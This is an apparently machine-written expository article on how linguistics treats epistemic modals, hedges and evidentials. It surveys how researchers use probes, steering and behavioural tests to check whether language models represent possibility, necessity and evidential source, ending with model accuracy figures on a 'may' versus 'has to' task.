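# How language models represent possibility, necessity and evidential source internally

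## What modals, hedges and evidentials are, and how a model's internal states are read

Epistemic modality and evidentiality are the parts of language that mark how certain a claim is and how the speaker came to know it. One claim in five forms shows what they do:

- The water is off.
- The water might be off.
- The water must be off.
- I think the water is off.
- The neighbour says the water is off.

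All five sentences are about the same water supply, but a listener would act differently on each. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next piece of text by training on huge amounts of it. Current models use all five forms fluently, but their fluency doesn't show what, if anything, inside the model corresponds to the differences between them. Researchers try to find out by examining the numbers a model computes while it processes such sentences. Understanding this research requires some terms from linguistics and the study of neural networks.

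### Commitment, hedges and epistemic modals

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, describe assertion as an act in which speakers commit to a proposition. A speaker's *commitment* is how strongly they stand behind the claim. Someone who says "I think the water is off" has more excuse if the tap then runs than someone who plainly asserts "The water is off." "I think" is a *hedge*, an expression that weakens commitment. According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows what it states, and a hedge replaces that signal with another, in this case that the speaker only thinks so. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge both reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes which attitudes the hearer may reasonably form.

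"Might" and "must" are *epistemic modals*, words that express what is possible or necessary given some body of information. A claim is epistemically possible if the information does not rule it out, and epistemically necessary if the information guarantees it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* compares epistemic possibilities to a detective's list of suspects, which is long while there is little evidence. If a kitchen tap runs dry, the supply could be off, the valve under the sink could be closed, or the tap could be blocked. Nothing yet rules out the first explanation, so the householder can say "The water might be off." After finding the valve open and learning that the taps next door are also dry, the householder can say "The water must be off," because the householder has more information, even though the supply has not changed.

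"Must" also suggests that the speaker inferred the answer. In *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, von Fintel and Gillies (2010) point out that someone looking at pouring rain can say "It's raining" but would sound odd saying "It must be raining", whereas someone who sees only people coming in with wet umbrellas can say either. Similarly, the engineer who has just closed the main would not normally say that the water must be off.

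"Hedge" describes a word's function and "epistemic modal" describes its meaning, so a word such as "might" can be both. English uses several parts of speech for these purposes, which *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) groups into three: adjectives and adverbs such as "probable" and "certainly", verbs of attitude such as "believe" and "doubt", and auxiliaries such as "may" and "have to".

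Many of these words have other uses. "The water must be off before the plumber opens the pipe" states a requirement, not a conclusion drawn from evidence. Linguists call this use deontic, from the Greek word for duty. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* gives five readings of "have to", including the deontic ("Visitors have to leave by six p.m.") and the circumstantial ("I have to sneeze"), where the necessity comes from the speaker's physical state.

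Physical possibility differs from possibility relative to what someone knows. A householder with a well twenty metres deep may not know that a suction pump at the surface cannot lift water much more than ten metres. "The pump might reach it" is then correct relative to the householder's information, but physically the pump cannot reach the water. Conversely, an engineer who has just opened the main and watched the water flow cannot sincerely say that the supply might be off, even though supplies often fail and it is physically possible for this one to be off. *Event plausibility* refers to whether a described event is likely, unlikely, impossible or senseless in our world, regardless of what anyone knows about it. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the range with ways of chilling a drink: using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible,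 and using "yesterday" makes no sense.

### Evidentials

An *evidential* is a word or ending that marks how the speaker knows something, whether by witnessing it, inferring it or hearing it from someone else. English does this with ordinary vocabulary ("apparently", "reportedly", "I hear that", "the neighbour says"), and speakers can leave it out. Other languages build it into their grammar, and many linguists use "evidential" only for those cases. In Turkish, for instance, a past-tense verb takes one of two endings, depending on how the speaker knows about the event.

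| Turkish | Piece by piece | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmet gel-di | Ahmet come-PAST.DIRECT | Ahmet came (the speaker witnessed it) |
| Ahmet gel-miş | Ahmet come-PAST.INDIRECT | Ahmet came (the speaker inferred it or heard of it) |
| Sular kes-il-di | waters cut-PASSIVE-PAST.DIRECT | The water went off (witnessed) |
| Sular kes-il-miş | waters cut-PASSIVE-PAST.INDIRECT | The water went off (inferred or heard) |

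The sentences about Ahmet come from de Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter in an atlas of the world's grammars. Linguists write the two endings as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that change to match the verb, so *gör-* ("see") gives *gör-dü* and *gör-müş*. The labels "direct" and "indirect" are approximate. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) note that some linguists regard *-DI* as a plain past tense from which listeners only infer that the speaker was there. Karakaş and Şimşek also found that Turkish speakers' choice of ending shifts with how trustworthy the source is.

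Linguists who compare languages divide evidentials into direct and indirect, and divide the indirect ones into inferred and reported. Direct evidence is usually sight, but Koasati, a language of Louisiana and Texas, has an ending for things heard. A speaker can use it to show that they know the meat is charring because they hear it. Inferred evidentials mark claims based on traces or reasoning, and reported evidentials mark claims based on what someone else said. Of the 418 languages in de Haan's count, 181, including English, have no grammatical evidentials, 166 have only indirect ones, 71 have both kinds, and none has only direct ones.

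Some evidential systems make finer distinctions. In Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, the verb in "He played soccer" takes one of five endings, depending on whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, saw a trace such as a shoe print on the field, was told about it or has reason to assume it. Grzech and Bergqvist (2025), in *Epistemicity in language*, reproduce this set but doubt that even these endings really mark source of information.

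### Boye's map of epistemic meaning

Linguists have long argued over whether evidentials are a kind of epistemic modal, the reverse, or something separate. To address this question, Boye (2010), in *Semantic Maps and the Identification of Cross-Linguistic Generic Categories*, mapped meanings using data on 52 languages. Two meanings count as distinct if languages have expressions that carry one without the other. A line joins two meanings if some expressions cover both or have shifted from one to the other. The map's five regions are direct evidence, indirect evidence, certainty, probability and epistemic possibility.

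Boye connects direct and indirect evidence with a line on the map because Lega and several other languages have expressions that cover both. In Lega, a Bantu language of central Africa, a speaker can use the particle *ampó* on hearing a woman pound rice, which is direct evidence, and also on concluding from a man's odd behaviour that he forgot something, which is indirect.

All five regions are connected, and Boye has proposed treating them as one category, epistemicity, with evidentiality and epistemic modality as its subcategories. A word or suffix can still express one without the other. Kashaya, a language of California, has a suffix that marks a claim as inferred without implying how certain it is, and English "certainly" marks certainty without indicating the source.

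Li and colleagues, who tested language models within this framework, call the branches *evidence* and *commitment* (Boye's own later terms are justification and support). They divide commitment into three levels. Full support is certainty, neutral support is bare possibility with no lean either way, and partial support covers the stretch between. The five sentences about the water then fall out roughly like this:

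| Sentence | Evidence | Commitment to the water being off |
|---|---|---|
| The water is off | unmarked | full |
| The water might be off | unmarked | neutral |
| The water must be off | inferred | partial or full |
| I think the water is off | unmarked | partial |
| The neighbour says the water is off | reported | left open |

The row for "must" is disputed in both columns. Li and colleagues classify epistemic necessity as partial support, while von Fintel and Gillies hold that "must" is as strong as it can be. De Haan does not classify English "must" as an evidential, because it also expresses a degree of confidence.

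In the last row, the speaker who quotes the neighbour may believe every word or none. Karakaş and Şimşek built test items on this variation in commitment, with news about the water coming either from the city's text-message alert or from the lady next door. Both are reports, but most people would trust the alert more. Direct evidence can also leave a speaker uncertain, as when someone saw a figure at dusk bending over what looked like a valve. A single scale from "surely false" to "surely true" could roughly represent the commitment column, but not the evidence column.

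### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "The water might be off." is about six tokens, counting the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of *layers*. Each layer revises every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

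In models of this kind, information flows only forwards through the text, so what researchers can read from a hidden state depends on its position. At the word "water", the hidden states for "The water is off" and "The water might be off" are identical, because the sentences don't differ until the next word. At the full stop, they can differ in anything the model has computed about the whole sentence. Lepori and colleagues read the hidden states at the full stop of each sentence they studied.

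Reading hidden states requires access to the running model, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give the public for their strongest systems. Outside researchers mostly work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and often with small ones. Lepori and colleagues used eleven models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

### Probes and the difference in means

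A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states. The experimenter collects sentences with known labels, records the model's hidden states, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Geometrically, a hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers, and the weights define a *direction* in that space along which the property increases.

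The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the mean hidden state of the sentences that have the property, and $\mu_{-}$ is the mean of those that lack it. If we invent hidden states of two numbers each, the whole calculation fits on a page.

| Sentence | Hidden state at the full stop |
|---|---|
| The water might be off. | (3, 1) |
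| The shop might be shut. | (5, 3) |
| The water is off. | (0, 2) |
| The shop is shut. | (2, 0) |

The sentences with "might" have the mean (4, 2) and the plain ones the mean (1, 1), so the direction is

$$v = (4, 2) - (1, 1) = (3, 1).$$

To score a new sentence, the experimenter *projects* its hidden state onto $v$ by multiplying matching numbers and adding. If "The bus might be late" has the state (4, 1), its score is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. If "The bus is late" has the state (1, 3), its score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The higher score goes to the sentence with "might", which is the right answer. To classify a sentence on its own, without a partner to compare it with, the experimenter needs a cut-off, and the point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 1.5), supplies one: its score is 9. (Strictly, the projection is the score divided by the length of $v$, here √10. Dividing every score by the same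 number leaves their order alone.)

Lepori and colleagues did this with matched pairs, such as a sentence about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking a cake inside a sigh. They subtracted one hidden state from the other within each pair and averaged the differences, which gives the same vector as subtracting the averages. To choose a layer, they split the pairs into five parts, computed the vector from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing.

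A direction found this way picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets of sentences. In the toy example, each sentence in the first set contains the word "might" and is one word longer than its partner, so the vector could be tracking that word or sentence length instead of possibility. Testing the vector on "Perhaps the bus is late" would show whether it depends on the word "might", and testing it on a longer plain sentence would show whether it depends on length. Lepori and colleagues tested vectors from one dataset on others, including one with biologically impossible events instead of physically impossible ones. They also compared the vectors with random directions and with the directions along which hidden states vary most on ordinary Wikipedia text. Without comparisons like these, a probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret.

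### Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information

If a direction passes all these tests, the hidden state contains the information. But the experimenter chose the property and fitted the probe from outside, and the model's later layers may never use that information. In the toy example, suppose the rest of the model depends on the hidden state only through the first number minus three times the second. Adding $v$ = (3, 1) to any state changes that quantity by 3 − 3 = 0, so moving a state along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's output, even though the probe sorts all the sentences correctly.

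*Steering* is the usual test for an effect on behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches what the model writes. With $\alpha$ = 1, the state for "The bus is late" moves from (1, 3) to (4, 4) and its score rises from 6 to 16, well past the cut-off. If the model then continues as though the lateness were an open question, say by suggesting a look at the timetable, the direction has some causal influence. If nothing changes, the direction may be idle, at least at that layer.

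A positive result can also mislead. A large $\alpha$ can push the hidden state into a region that no real sentence produces, and strange output from there may have little to do with the property. An effect also shows only that the direction can change the output, not that the model relies on it without intervention. Deleting the hidden state's component along $v$ and checking whether a behaviour disappears comes closer to showing that. Lepori and colleagues worry that their own vectors might be by-products with no role in the model's behaviour, and they call their steering evidence against this preliminary.

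A linear probe that finds nothing is not conclusive either, because it may have missed information that the model encodes in a form no single direction captures. A more powerful probe carries the opposite risk, because it may learn to compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state.

### Calibration and AUROC

Studies of confidence mostly report one of two measures. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the claims it holds with 70 per cent confidence are true. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a true claim, above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that gave every true claim 90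 per cent confidence and every false claim 80 per cent would have an AUROC of 1 but be poorly calibrated, because none of the claims it held with 80 per cent confidence would be true.

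## Three accounts of what a model might represent

A model that writes "might", "must" and "reportedly" in the right places could do so in at least three ways. On the one-scale account, the model places every claim on a single scale from impossible to certain and picks the word by the claim's position. On the separate-features account, it separately represents what is possible, how strongly a speaker stands behind a claim and how the speaker knows it. On the wording account, it has learned which epistemic words appear in which contexts, and nothing inside it corresponds to the states those words describe.

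The one-scale and separate-features accounts come from semantics, the study of what words and sentences mean. The semanticists wrote about human language, mostly English, and proposed nothing about hidden states, so applying their theories to models is an inference. A theory could be right about English and still describe poorly how a network stores what it has learned.

### One scale of plausibility

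Suppose a child has put a toy away in one of three boxes. Going by past evenings, the chance that it is in box A is 70 per cent, in B 27 per cent and in C 3 per cent. A *threshold semantics* ties epistemic words to numbers like these: a word is true of a claim if the claim's probability, given the available information, passes a certain mark. With Pr(φ) for the probability of a claim φ, and θ for a high threshold such as 0.95, the marks are

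$$\text{might } \varphi:\ \Pr(\varphi) \ge 1-\theta$$

$$\text{probably } \varphi:\ \Pr(\varphi) > 0.5$$

$$\text{must } \varphi:\ \Pr(\varphi) > \theta$$

"The toy might be in B" is true because B's probability, 0.27, is above 0.05, and "The toy might be in C" is false. "The toy is probably in A" is true. No single box is probable enough for "must", but "The toy must be in A or B" is true because the two boxes have a combined probability of 0.97.

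The same θ serves for "might" and "must" because "The water might be off" amounts to denying that the water must be on. If "must not φ" is false, the probability of not-φ is at most θ, so the probability of φ is at least 1 − θ. Del Pinal's *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals* sets out this kind of theory but uses > for "might" as well; I use ≥ so that "might φ" is exactly the denial of "must not φ". In this theory, "possible" applies at any probability above 0, and "certain" only at exactly 1. So it is possible that the toy is in C, even though it is false that it might be.

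The philosopher Eric Swanson proposed a threshold for "might", and the linguist Daniel Lassiter adopted it. Lassiter's *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* (2010) starts from the grammar of "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain". These words behave partly like modals and partly like adjectives of degree, since one thing can be more likely than another, or almost certain. Lassiter argues that all four share one scale with a bottom and a top, and that this scale is ordinary numerical probability.

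The philosopher Seth Yalcin, often grouped with Swanson and Lassiter, only partly shares their view. Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, point out that Yalcin uses probability for "probably" and for comparisons of likelihood, but for "might" he requires that the claim hold in at least one situation that the information leaves open. This rule usually gives the same result as one based on probability, but the two can differ when an outcome has zero probability. For example, a dart thrown at a board has zero probability of landing on any one exact point, yet it might land there. A full one-scale account needs Swanson and Lassiter's version, in which probability determines "might" too.

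*Talking about probability* (2015) starts from the finding that people's willingness to call an outcome "probable" depends on how many alternatives they have in mind. They may call a 40 per cent chance probable when there are ten alternatives but not when there is only one. This is compatible with a single scale, since only the threshold for using the word moves, but an experimenter can't expect "probable" to correspond to one fixed value in a model.

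The best argument for putting probability into the meanings of these words is that it correctly predicts which inferences are valid. Suppose the three boxes are equally likely. The toy is then at least as likely to be in A as in B, and at least as likely to be in A as in C. It doesn't follow that the toy is at least as likely to be in A as in B or C, because the probability of A is one third and the probability of B or C is two thirds. But an older theory, due to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, allows this inference because it bases likelihood on a ranking of situations. On that theory, A is at least as likely as B-or-C if every situation with the toy in B or C has a counterpart, with the toy in A, that ranks at least as high. When the three boxes are tied, every such situation has one. Yalcin collected this and other cases. Holliday and Icard list them as thirteen patterns of inference that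 a theory should accept and three that it should reject, and a theory based on probability handles all sixteen correctly.

Holliday and Icard also show that a scale can pass all sixteen tests even if its values don't add up as probabilities do. It is enough that comparisons between two claims don't depend on what the claims have in common. For example, "Brazil or Qatar will win the World Cup" is at least as likely as "the US or Qatar will win" exactly when Brazil is at least as likely to win as the US. This helps the one-scale account of models, because a probe's scores rank sentences, but there is no reason to expect the scores to be probabilities.

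The one-scale account is economical because a single estimate of a claim's plausibility could determine which hedge a model uses, whether it rates an event as likely or impossible, and whether it answers at all. Language models already compute next-token probabilities, but these don't measure plausibility. "The water is off" may be an unlikely string because people rarely write it, however likely the water is to be off. On the one-scale account, the model therefore has to compute the claim's plausibility separately and use it to select epistemic words.

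### Kratzer's possible worlds and the three boxes

In Kratzer's semantics, modals are about *possible worlds*, complete ways things could be. For the toy only three kinds matter, so call them a, b and c, after the box that holds it. Two ingredients determine whether a modal sentence is true. The *modal base* is a body of information, which leaves some set of worlds B open. The *ordering source* is a set of assumptions about how things normally go, which ranks the open worlds. Write Best(B) for the worlds in B that no other world in B outranks. Then

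$$\text{must } \varphi \text{ is true if } \varphi \text{ holds in every world in } \mathrm{Best}(B)$$

$$\text{might } \varphi \text{ is true if } \varphi \text{ holds in some world in } \mathrm{Best}(B)$$

Now let someone look for the toy, with or without the assumption that the child puts it back in A.

| What the searcher knows | Open worlds | Assumed to be normal | Best worlds | It must be in | It might be in |
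|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in one of the boxes | a, b, c | nothing | a, b, c | – | A, B, C |
| It is in one of the boxes | a, b, c | toy goes in A | a | A | A |
| Box A is empty | b, c | toy goes in A | b, c | – | B, C |
| Boxes A and B are empty | c | toy goes in A | c | C | C |

In the second row, "The toy must be in A" is true even if things didn't go normally that evening and the toy is actually in B. Kratzer's "must" is therefore weaker than a plain statement. In the last row, the ordering source has no effect because the information leaves only one world open.

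None of this depends on how likely each box is, so the verdicts can differ from those of the threshold theory. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of having lost. With θ at 0.95, the threshold theory therefore makes "This ticket must have lost" true of every ticket but "All the tickets must have lost" false. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) rightly includes the corresponding inference with "probably" among the fallacies in its test, since two claims can each be probable when their conjunction isn't. With "must", the same inference sounds fine, and it is valid on Kratzer's theory because if each claim holds in all the best worlds, their conjunction does too. Kratzer's theory avoids the absurd conclusion that all the tickets must have lost because no consistent set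 of assumptions about what is normal could have every ticket losing.

Kratzer's approach also extends to requirements. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) summarises the standard view that "must" in "You must eat this cookie" ranges over the worlds in which everyone meets the actual requirements. The same definition, applied to different sets of worlds, covers both the deduction that the toy must be in C and the rule that it must go in A. A probability threshold can't explain the rule, because the rule doesn't depend on how likely the child is to obey it. If models represent modality in Kratzer's way, they might use some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of "must".

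### Whether "must" weakens a claim

In the last row of the table, the searcher has opened A and B and found them empty, so it is natural to say "It must be in C." Saying this would be odd if the searcher had opened C first and seen the toy. Both searchers can be fully certain, and so assign the same probability to the toy being in C, but they know it in different ways. Von Fintel and Gillies use a similar case, with a lost ball, as their central example to argue that "must" signals inference without weakening the claim.

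Their later formulation makes the separation exact. von Fintel and Gillies (2021), in *Still going strong*, give each speaker a *kernel* K, the list of things the speaker knows directly enough. The open worlds B are those in which everything on the list is true. "Must φ" then has two conditions:

- No single item in K settles whether φ is true. If one does, the sentence is out of place.
- φ holds in every world in B.

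The searcher who found A and B empty has three items in the kernel: the toy is in A, B or C; it isn't in A; and it isn't in B. No single item settles whether the toy is in C, but together they leave only c, the world where it is. The searcher who looked in C has an item that settles the question by itself. The same worlds are open for both searchers, but only the first can say that the toy "must" be in C.

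von Fintel and Gillies offer several arguments that nothing weak is left in the word. From "If Carl is at the party, then Lenny must be" and "Carl is at the party" it seems to follow that Lenny is there, and not merely that he very likely is. Someone caught out by the weather can protest "I only said it might be raining", but "I only said it must be raining" is absurd. And a speaker with a slight doubt avoids the word. If people come in with wet umbrellas on the day before a film crew is due to start up its rain machines, a careful observer says that it is probably raining.

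Lassiter replies with an advertisement in which the seller of an old Mustang writes of its mileage that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Lassiter also ran an experiment about a 1,000-ticket raffle in which Bill held one ticket. 58 per cent of the participants shown the claim that Bill must not have won agreed with it, and 92 per cent of those shown the claim that it was possible he had won agreed with that. If the two groups think alike, at least half of people accept both claims. von Fintel and Gillies object that no participant judged both sentences, and they cite a later study by Ricciardi and colleagues in which the same people judged both and the result did not persist. They explain the Mustang advertisement as a shift midway, in which the writer first ignores remote possibilities and then considers them. When a sentence leaves no room for such a shift, they find it incoherent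 to combine "must" with uncertainty. For example, an insurer could sensibly reserve a test for patients who aren't certain to have a disease but likely have it, but not for patients who aren't certain to have it but must have it.

A shift of that kind ought to rescue other combinations too, and experiments by Del Pinal and Waldon suggest that it doesn't. Their participants read about a second-hand bicycle. They found "The bike must be from the 60s, but it's possible that it isn't" a good deal more acceptable than the same sentence ending in "but it might not be", which they rated no better than a flat contradiction. Replacing "must" with "it's certain" also ruined the sentence. Del Pinal concludes that "must" is weaker than "certain" and "might" stronger than "possible", but explains this without lowering the threshold. In that account "must φ" requires probability 1 after the speaker has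 taken some shared assumptions about the world for granted:

$$\text{must } \varphi:\ \Pr(\varphi \mid \text{normality assumptions}) = 1$$

This is Kratzer's idea in probabilistic form. It differs from a threshold account in what the speaker believes. Someone with a raffle ticket can be almost certain that they lost without believing it outright, but someone who says "I must have lost" does seem to believe it.

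The bicycle results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of "must", and the dispute isn't over; even the reviewers of von Fintel and Gillies's paper rejected some of its judgements. For models, though, the argument about strength matters less than the evidential component of "must", which Lassiter also accepts, according to von Fintel and Gillies. So the leading threshold theorist doesn't think one scale is enough for English. A one-scale account of models goes further than the semantic theory that supplies its formulas, because it implies that models lack something English speakers have.

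### Evidentials and the speaker who doesn't believe the report

If "must" combines necessity with inference, the endings that languages such as Turkish use for indirect evidence may also be epistemic modals. Roumyana Izvorski argued in 1997 that the indirect past in Bulgarian and Turkish is one. On her account, a speaker who uses it asserts that the claim holds in the relevant worlds and takes for granted that their evidence is indirect. Lisa Matthewson and colleagues made a similar case in 2007 for St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia.

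Martina Faller's 2002 study of Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, instead treated evidentials as operators on the speech act, the thing a speaker does by uttering the sentence. A speaker who makes a plain statement asserts the claim, but one who adds the reportative ending only presents it as something that somebody else has asserted. Sarah Murray's work on Cheyenne, spoken in Montana and Oklahoma, likewise explains the difference by what the speaker does in the conversation. A speaker using the reportative tells the hearer that there is a report, but doesn't propose that anyone accept its content.

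One test of whether a reportative is a modal is whether speakers can use it for a report they know is false. In Faller's best-known example, a speaker uses the reportative to say that certain people left the speaker a lot of money, then says that those people didn't leave a cent. Murray found that Cheyenne speakers can do the same. If the reportative worked like "must", this would be as unacceptable as "The water must be off, but it isn't." Matthewson and colleagues found that it is unacceptable in St'át'imcets, and took this as evidence that the St'át'imcets reportative is a modal. The languages may just differ. Von Fintel and Gillies, who think that English modals are evidentials, accept that many evidentials in other languages don't behave like epistemic modals.

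A second test is to embed the word in a question. A remark about one's own speech act, such as "frankly", should not become part of what is asked, but modals do. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, a player who asks "Do there have to be two reds?" wants to know whether the clues so far guarantee two reds. Von Fintel and Gillies use this to reject the view, which goes back to Kant and Frege, that "must" adds only a comment on the speaker's grounds.

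The modal theory can still account for a speaker who disbelieves the report by changing the modal base. If the relevant worlds are those that fit the report, whether or not it is true, then a claim can hold in all of them and still be false. But the theory then needs separate settings for where the information comes from and whether the speaker vouches for it. On either theory, a speaker can mark the source of a claim without any commitment to its truth.

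A single scale has no one position for a report that the speaker may or may not believe, so Karakaş and Şimşek adopt a framework from Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari that separates the source of the information, the speaker's commitment and the speaker's information state. An information state is *veridical* for a claim if the claim is true in every world compatible with that information, and *nonveridical* if it is true in some of those worlds and false in others. In this framework, an expression can indicate that the speaker leans towards a claim without being fully committed to it.

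The separate-features account applies the same division to hidden states, with one feature for source and another for commitment. The features need not be independent in practice. People mostly vouch for what they have seen and are more careful with what they have heard, so source and commitment would be strongly correlated in a model's training text, and their directions in the model could overlap a good deal. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs examples of the unusual combinations, such as a speaker who trusts a report or doubts what they saw.

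### Words without the states behind them

On the wording account, models have neither the scale nor the separate features. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and epistemic words follow many patterns that a model could learn from text alone. "Reportedly" is common in news, "may" in medical advice, and "must" after "so". People usually write "I think" because they are uncertain, but the training text contains only their words. A model can learn that people hedge about tomorrow's weather without having any confidence of its own about it.

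The claim that a model learns only the distribution of "might" in text can't be tested if it is stated loosely. That distribution depends on what writers know, so a model that predicted the word very well would probably need to track what writers know, and someone could still call that learning a distribution. The account becomes testable if it says that what the model has learned stays attached to particular words and phrases. For example, a story can imply that a toy must be in box C without using a modal, by saying that the toy is in one of three boxes and that a searcher found A and B empty. If the model represents necessity, its hidden states at the end of that story should resemble those after "The toy must be in C," whereas there is no reason to expect this if it has learned only the wording.

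An intermediate possibility is that a model represents that the searcher in the story is sure, or that a narrator is guessing, but has no such state of its own when it writes "I think" itself. Good results in tests on stories therefore don't imply good results in tests on the model's own answers, or vice versa.

*The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals* (Holliday and Mandelkern, 2022) discusses sentences such as "It is raining and it might not be," which sounds contradictory. Philosophers call such sentences *epistemic contradictions*. They resemble *Moore sentences*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, such as "It is raining and I don't know that it is." Nobody can sensibly assert a Moore sentence, even though it often rains without the speaker knowing. The usual explanation for why it can't be asserted is that one should assert only what one knows, and nobody can know both halves at once.

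To see whether the same explanation covers epistemic contradictions, Holliday and Mandelkern put both kinds where nobody is asserting them.

| | Moore sentence | Epistemic contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | Sue is the winner but I don't know it (bad) | Sue is the winner but she might not be (bad) |
| After "suppose" | Suppose Sue is the winner but I don't know it (fine) | Suppose Sue is the winner but she might not be (bad) |

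The same split appears after "if" and "it could be that", and inside "either ... or". In each of these positions, epistemic contradictions behave like "Sue is the winner and isn't the winner."

This is a problem for any theory on which "might" merely describes somebody's information. If "She might not be the winner" meant "For all I know, she isn't the winner", the two columns should match. A threshold has the same problem if it just reports a probability, because Sue can be the winner while the evidence gives her a 30 per cent chance of not being. Declaring the sentences contradictory doesn't work either. In classical logic, if two claims can't both be true, each implies that the other is false, so "Sue might not be the winner" would imply that she isn't, which is absurd. Holliday and Mandelkern therefore give up that rule, and some others, for reasoning that mixes modal and non-modal sentences.

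The boxes also illustrate one of the others. One of the boxes holds the toy, but nobody has looked yet, so each box might not hold it. Classical logic lets us combine these premises box by box and conclude that some box holds the toy and might not hold it, which is another epistemic contradiction. English speakers accept the premises but not the conclusion.

These patterns make good tests because familiar phrasing gives a model little help. Text rarely contains "Suppose Sue is the winner but she might not be", so a model that had learned only common word combinations would have little reason to treat it differently from its Moorean counterpart. Some models will have been trained on philosophy papers that discuss these examples, so new ones are better. Holliday and colleagues repeat each of their inferences with invented words, as in "the flugel was blimmed", so that a model can't rely on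 the content. Hasan and colleagues keep the inference fixed and change the wording around it. They vary whether the question asks if a conclusion is correct, true or valid, or if it follows. They also move the negation and swap the names and activities. A model that represents what the words mean should give the same answer every time, except where negating the question reverses it.

Failing such a test is limited evidence that a model doesn't represent possibility, because the model could represent it at a middle layer and still answer an unfamiliar question wrongly. Passing is also inconclusive, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether one scale or several features produced the answers. Probes and steering can help with both problems.

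### What each account predicts

The predictions below, which no semanticist derived, follow only if a model's hidden states mirror the structure of the corresponding theory. A model could instead compute threshold verdicts from several separate features, or store them in a form that no single direction captures. Each account could also be right about part of the vocabulary. For instance, "might" and "probably" could lie on one scale while evidential source has a direction of its own.

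| Test | One scale | Separate features | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on "might" and "must", tried on "perhaps", "certainly" and stories without modals | Still works, and also ranks events by plausibility | Still works, but ranks plausibility imperfectly and doesn't sort claims by source | Fails once the familiar words are gone |
| Probe for seen against inferred, with probability held equal and tried on new stories | Finds nothing | Works | Works only where words such as "saw" or "so" recur |
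| Steering along the direction for possibility | Hedges, likelihood ratings and confidence all shift together | Judgements of possibility shift, while source marking can stay the same | Some words become more frequent, but the model's conclusions don't change |
| Steering along a direction for source | No such direction apart from plausibility | "It must be in C" gives way to "It is in C" with no change in likelihood | Reporting words come and go, with no effect on what the model treats as known |
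| Behaviour: the toy is certainly in C | "Must" is equally good whether someone saw the toy or ruled out A and B | "Must" is good only after ruling out A and B | The choice changes with the phrasing of the story |
| Behaviour: each raffle ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of having lost | Accepts "must have lost" for each ticket but not for all together | Accepts it for all together if it accepts it for each | Answers change with the names and the form of the question |
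| Behaviour: a report followed by a denial | Clashes, as "It is probably off, but it isn't" does | Acceptable, because reporting doesn't commit the speaker | Acceptable in common phrasings, unreliable in rare ones |

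## What models make of the words must, might and probably

If the wording account is right, a model's choice between "might" and "must" should depend more on how a story is phrased than on what it establishes. Experimenters can test this without looking inside the model, either by changing what the story establishes and seeing which word the model picks, or by asking the model what follows from a sentence containing "must" or "might".

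### Choosing between "may" and "has to"

Li and colleagues built 150 stories from five templates, each with two versions. In one template, a toy is in a red, green or blue box. One version rules out the red and green boxes, so the toy has to be in the blue one, while the other rules out only the red box, so the toy may be in the blue one. The models chose between "may" and "has to" in three answer formats: writing the word that fills a gap, giving that word's number, or giving the number of a whole sentence. Fifty of the stories were plain, fifty followed a solved example, and fifty asked about an imagined alternative, such as where the toy would be if Tom had not moved it the day before.

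A model that always picks the same word gets half the answers right. Li and colleagues therefore also report paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right. From the two figures we can work out how often a model ignored the difference between the versions. If *b* is the share of pairs with both answers right and *o* the share with exactly one right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \tfrac{1}{2}o, \quad\text{so}\quad o = 2(\text{accuracy} - b).$$

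The two versions call for different words, so a model that got exactly one version right must have given the same word for both, assuming it always answered with one of those two words.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Both versions right (%) | Same word twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2 | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1 | 11.8 | 86.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 45.1 | 54.4 |
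| Llama3-70B | 79.6 | 59.1 | 41.0 |
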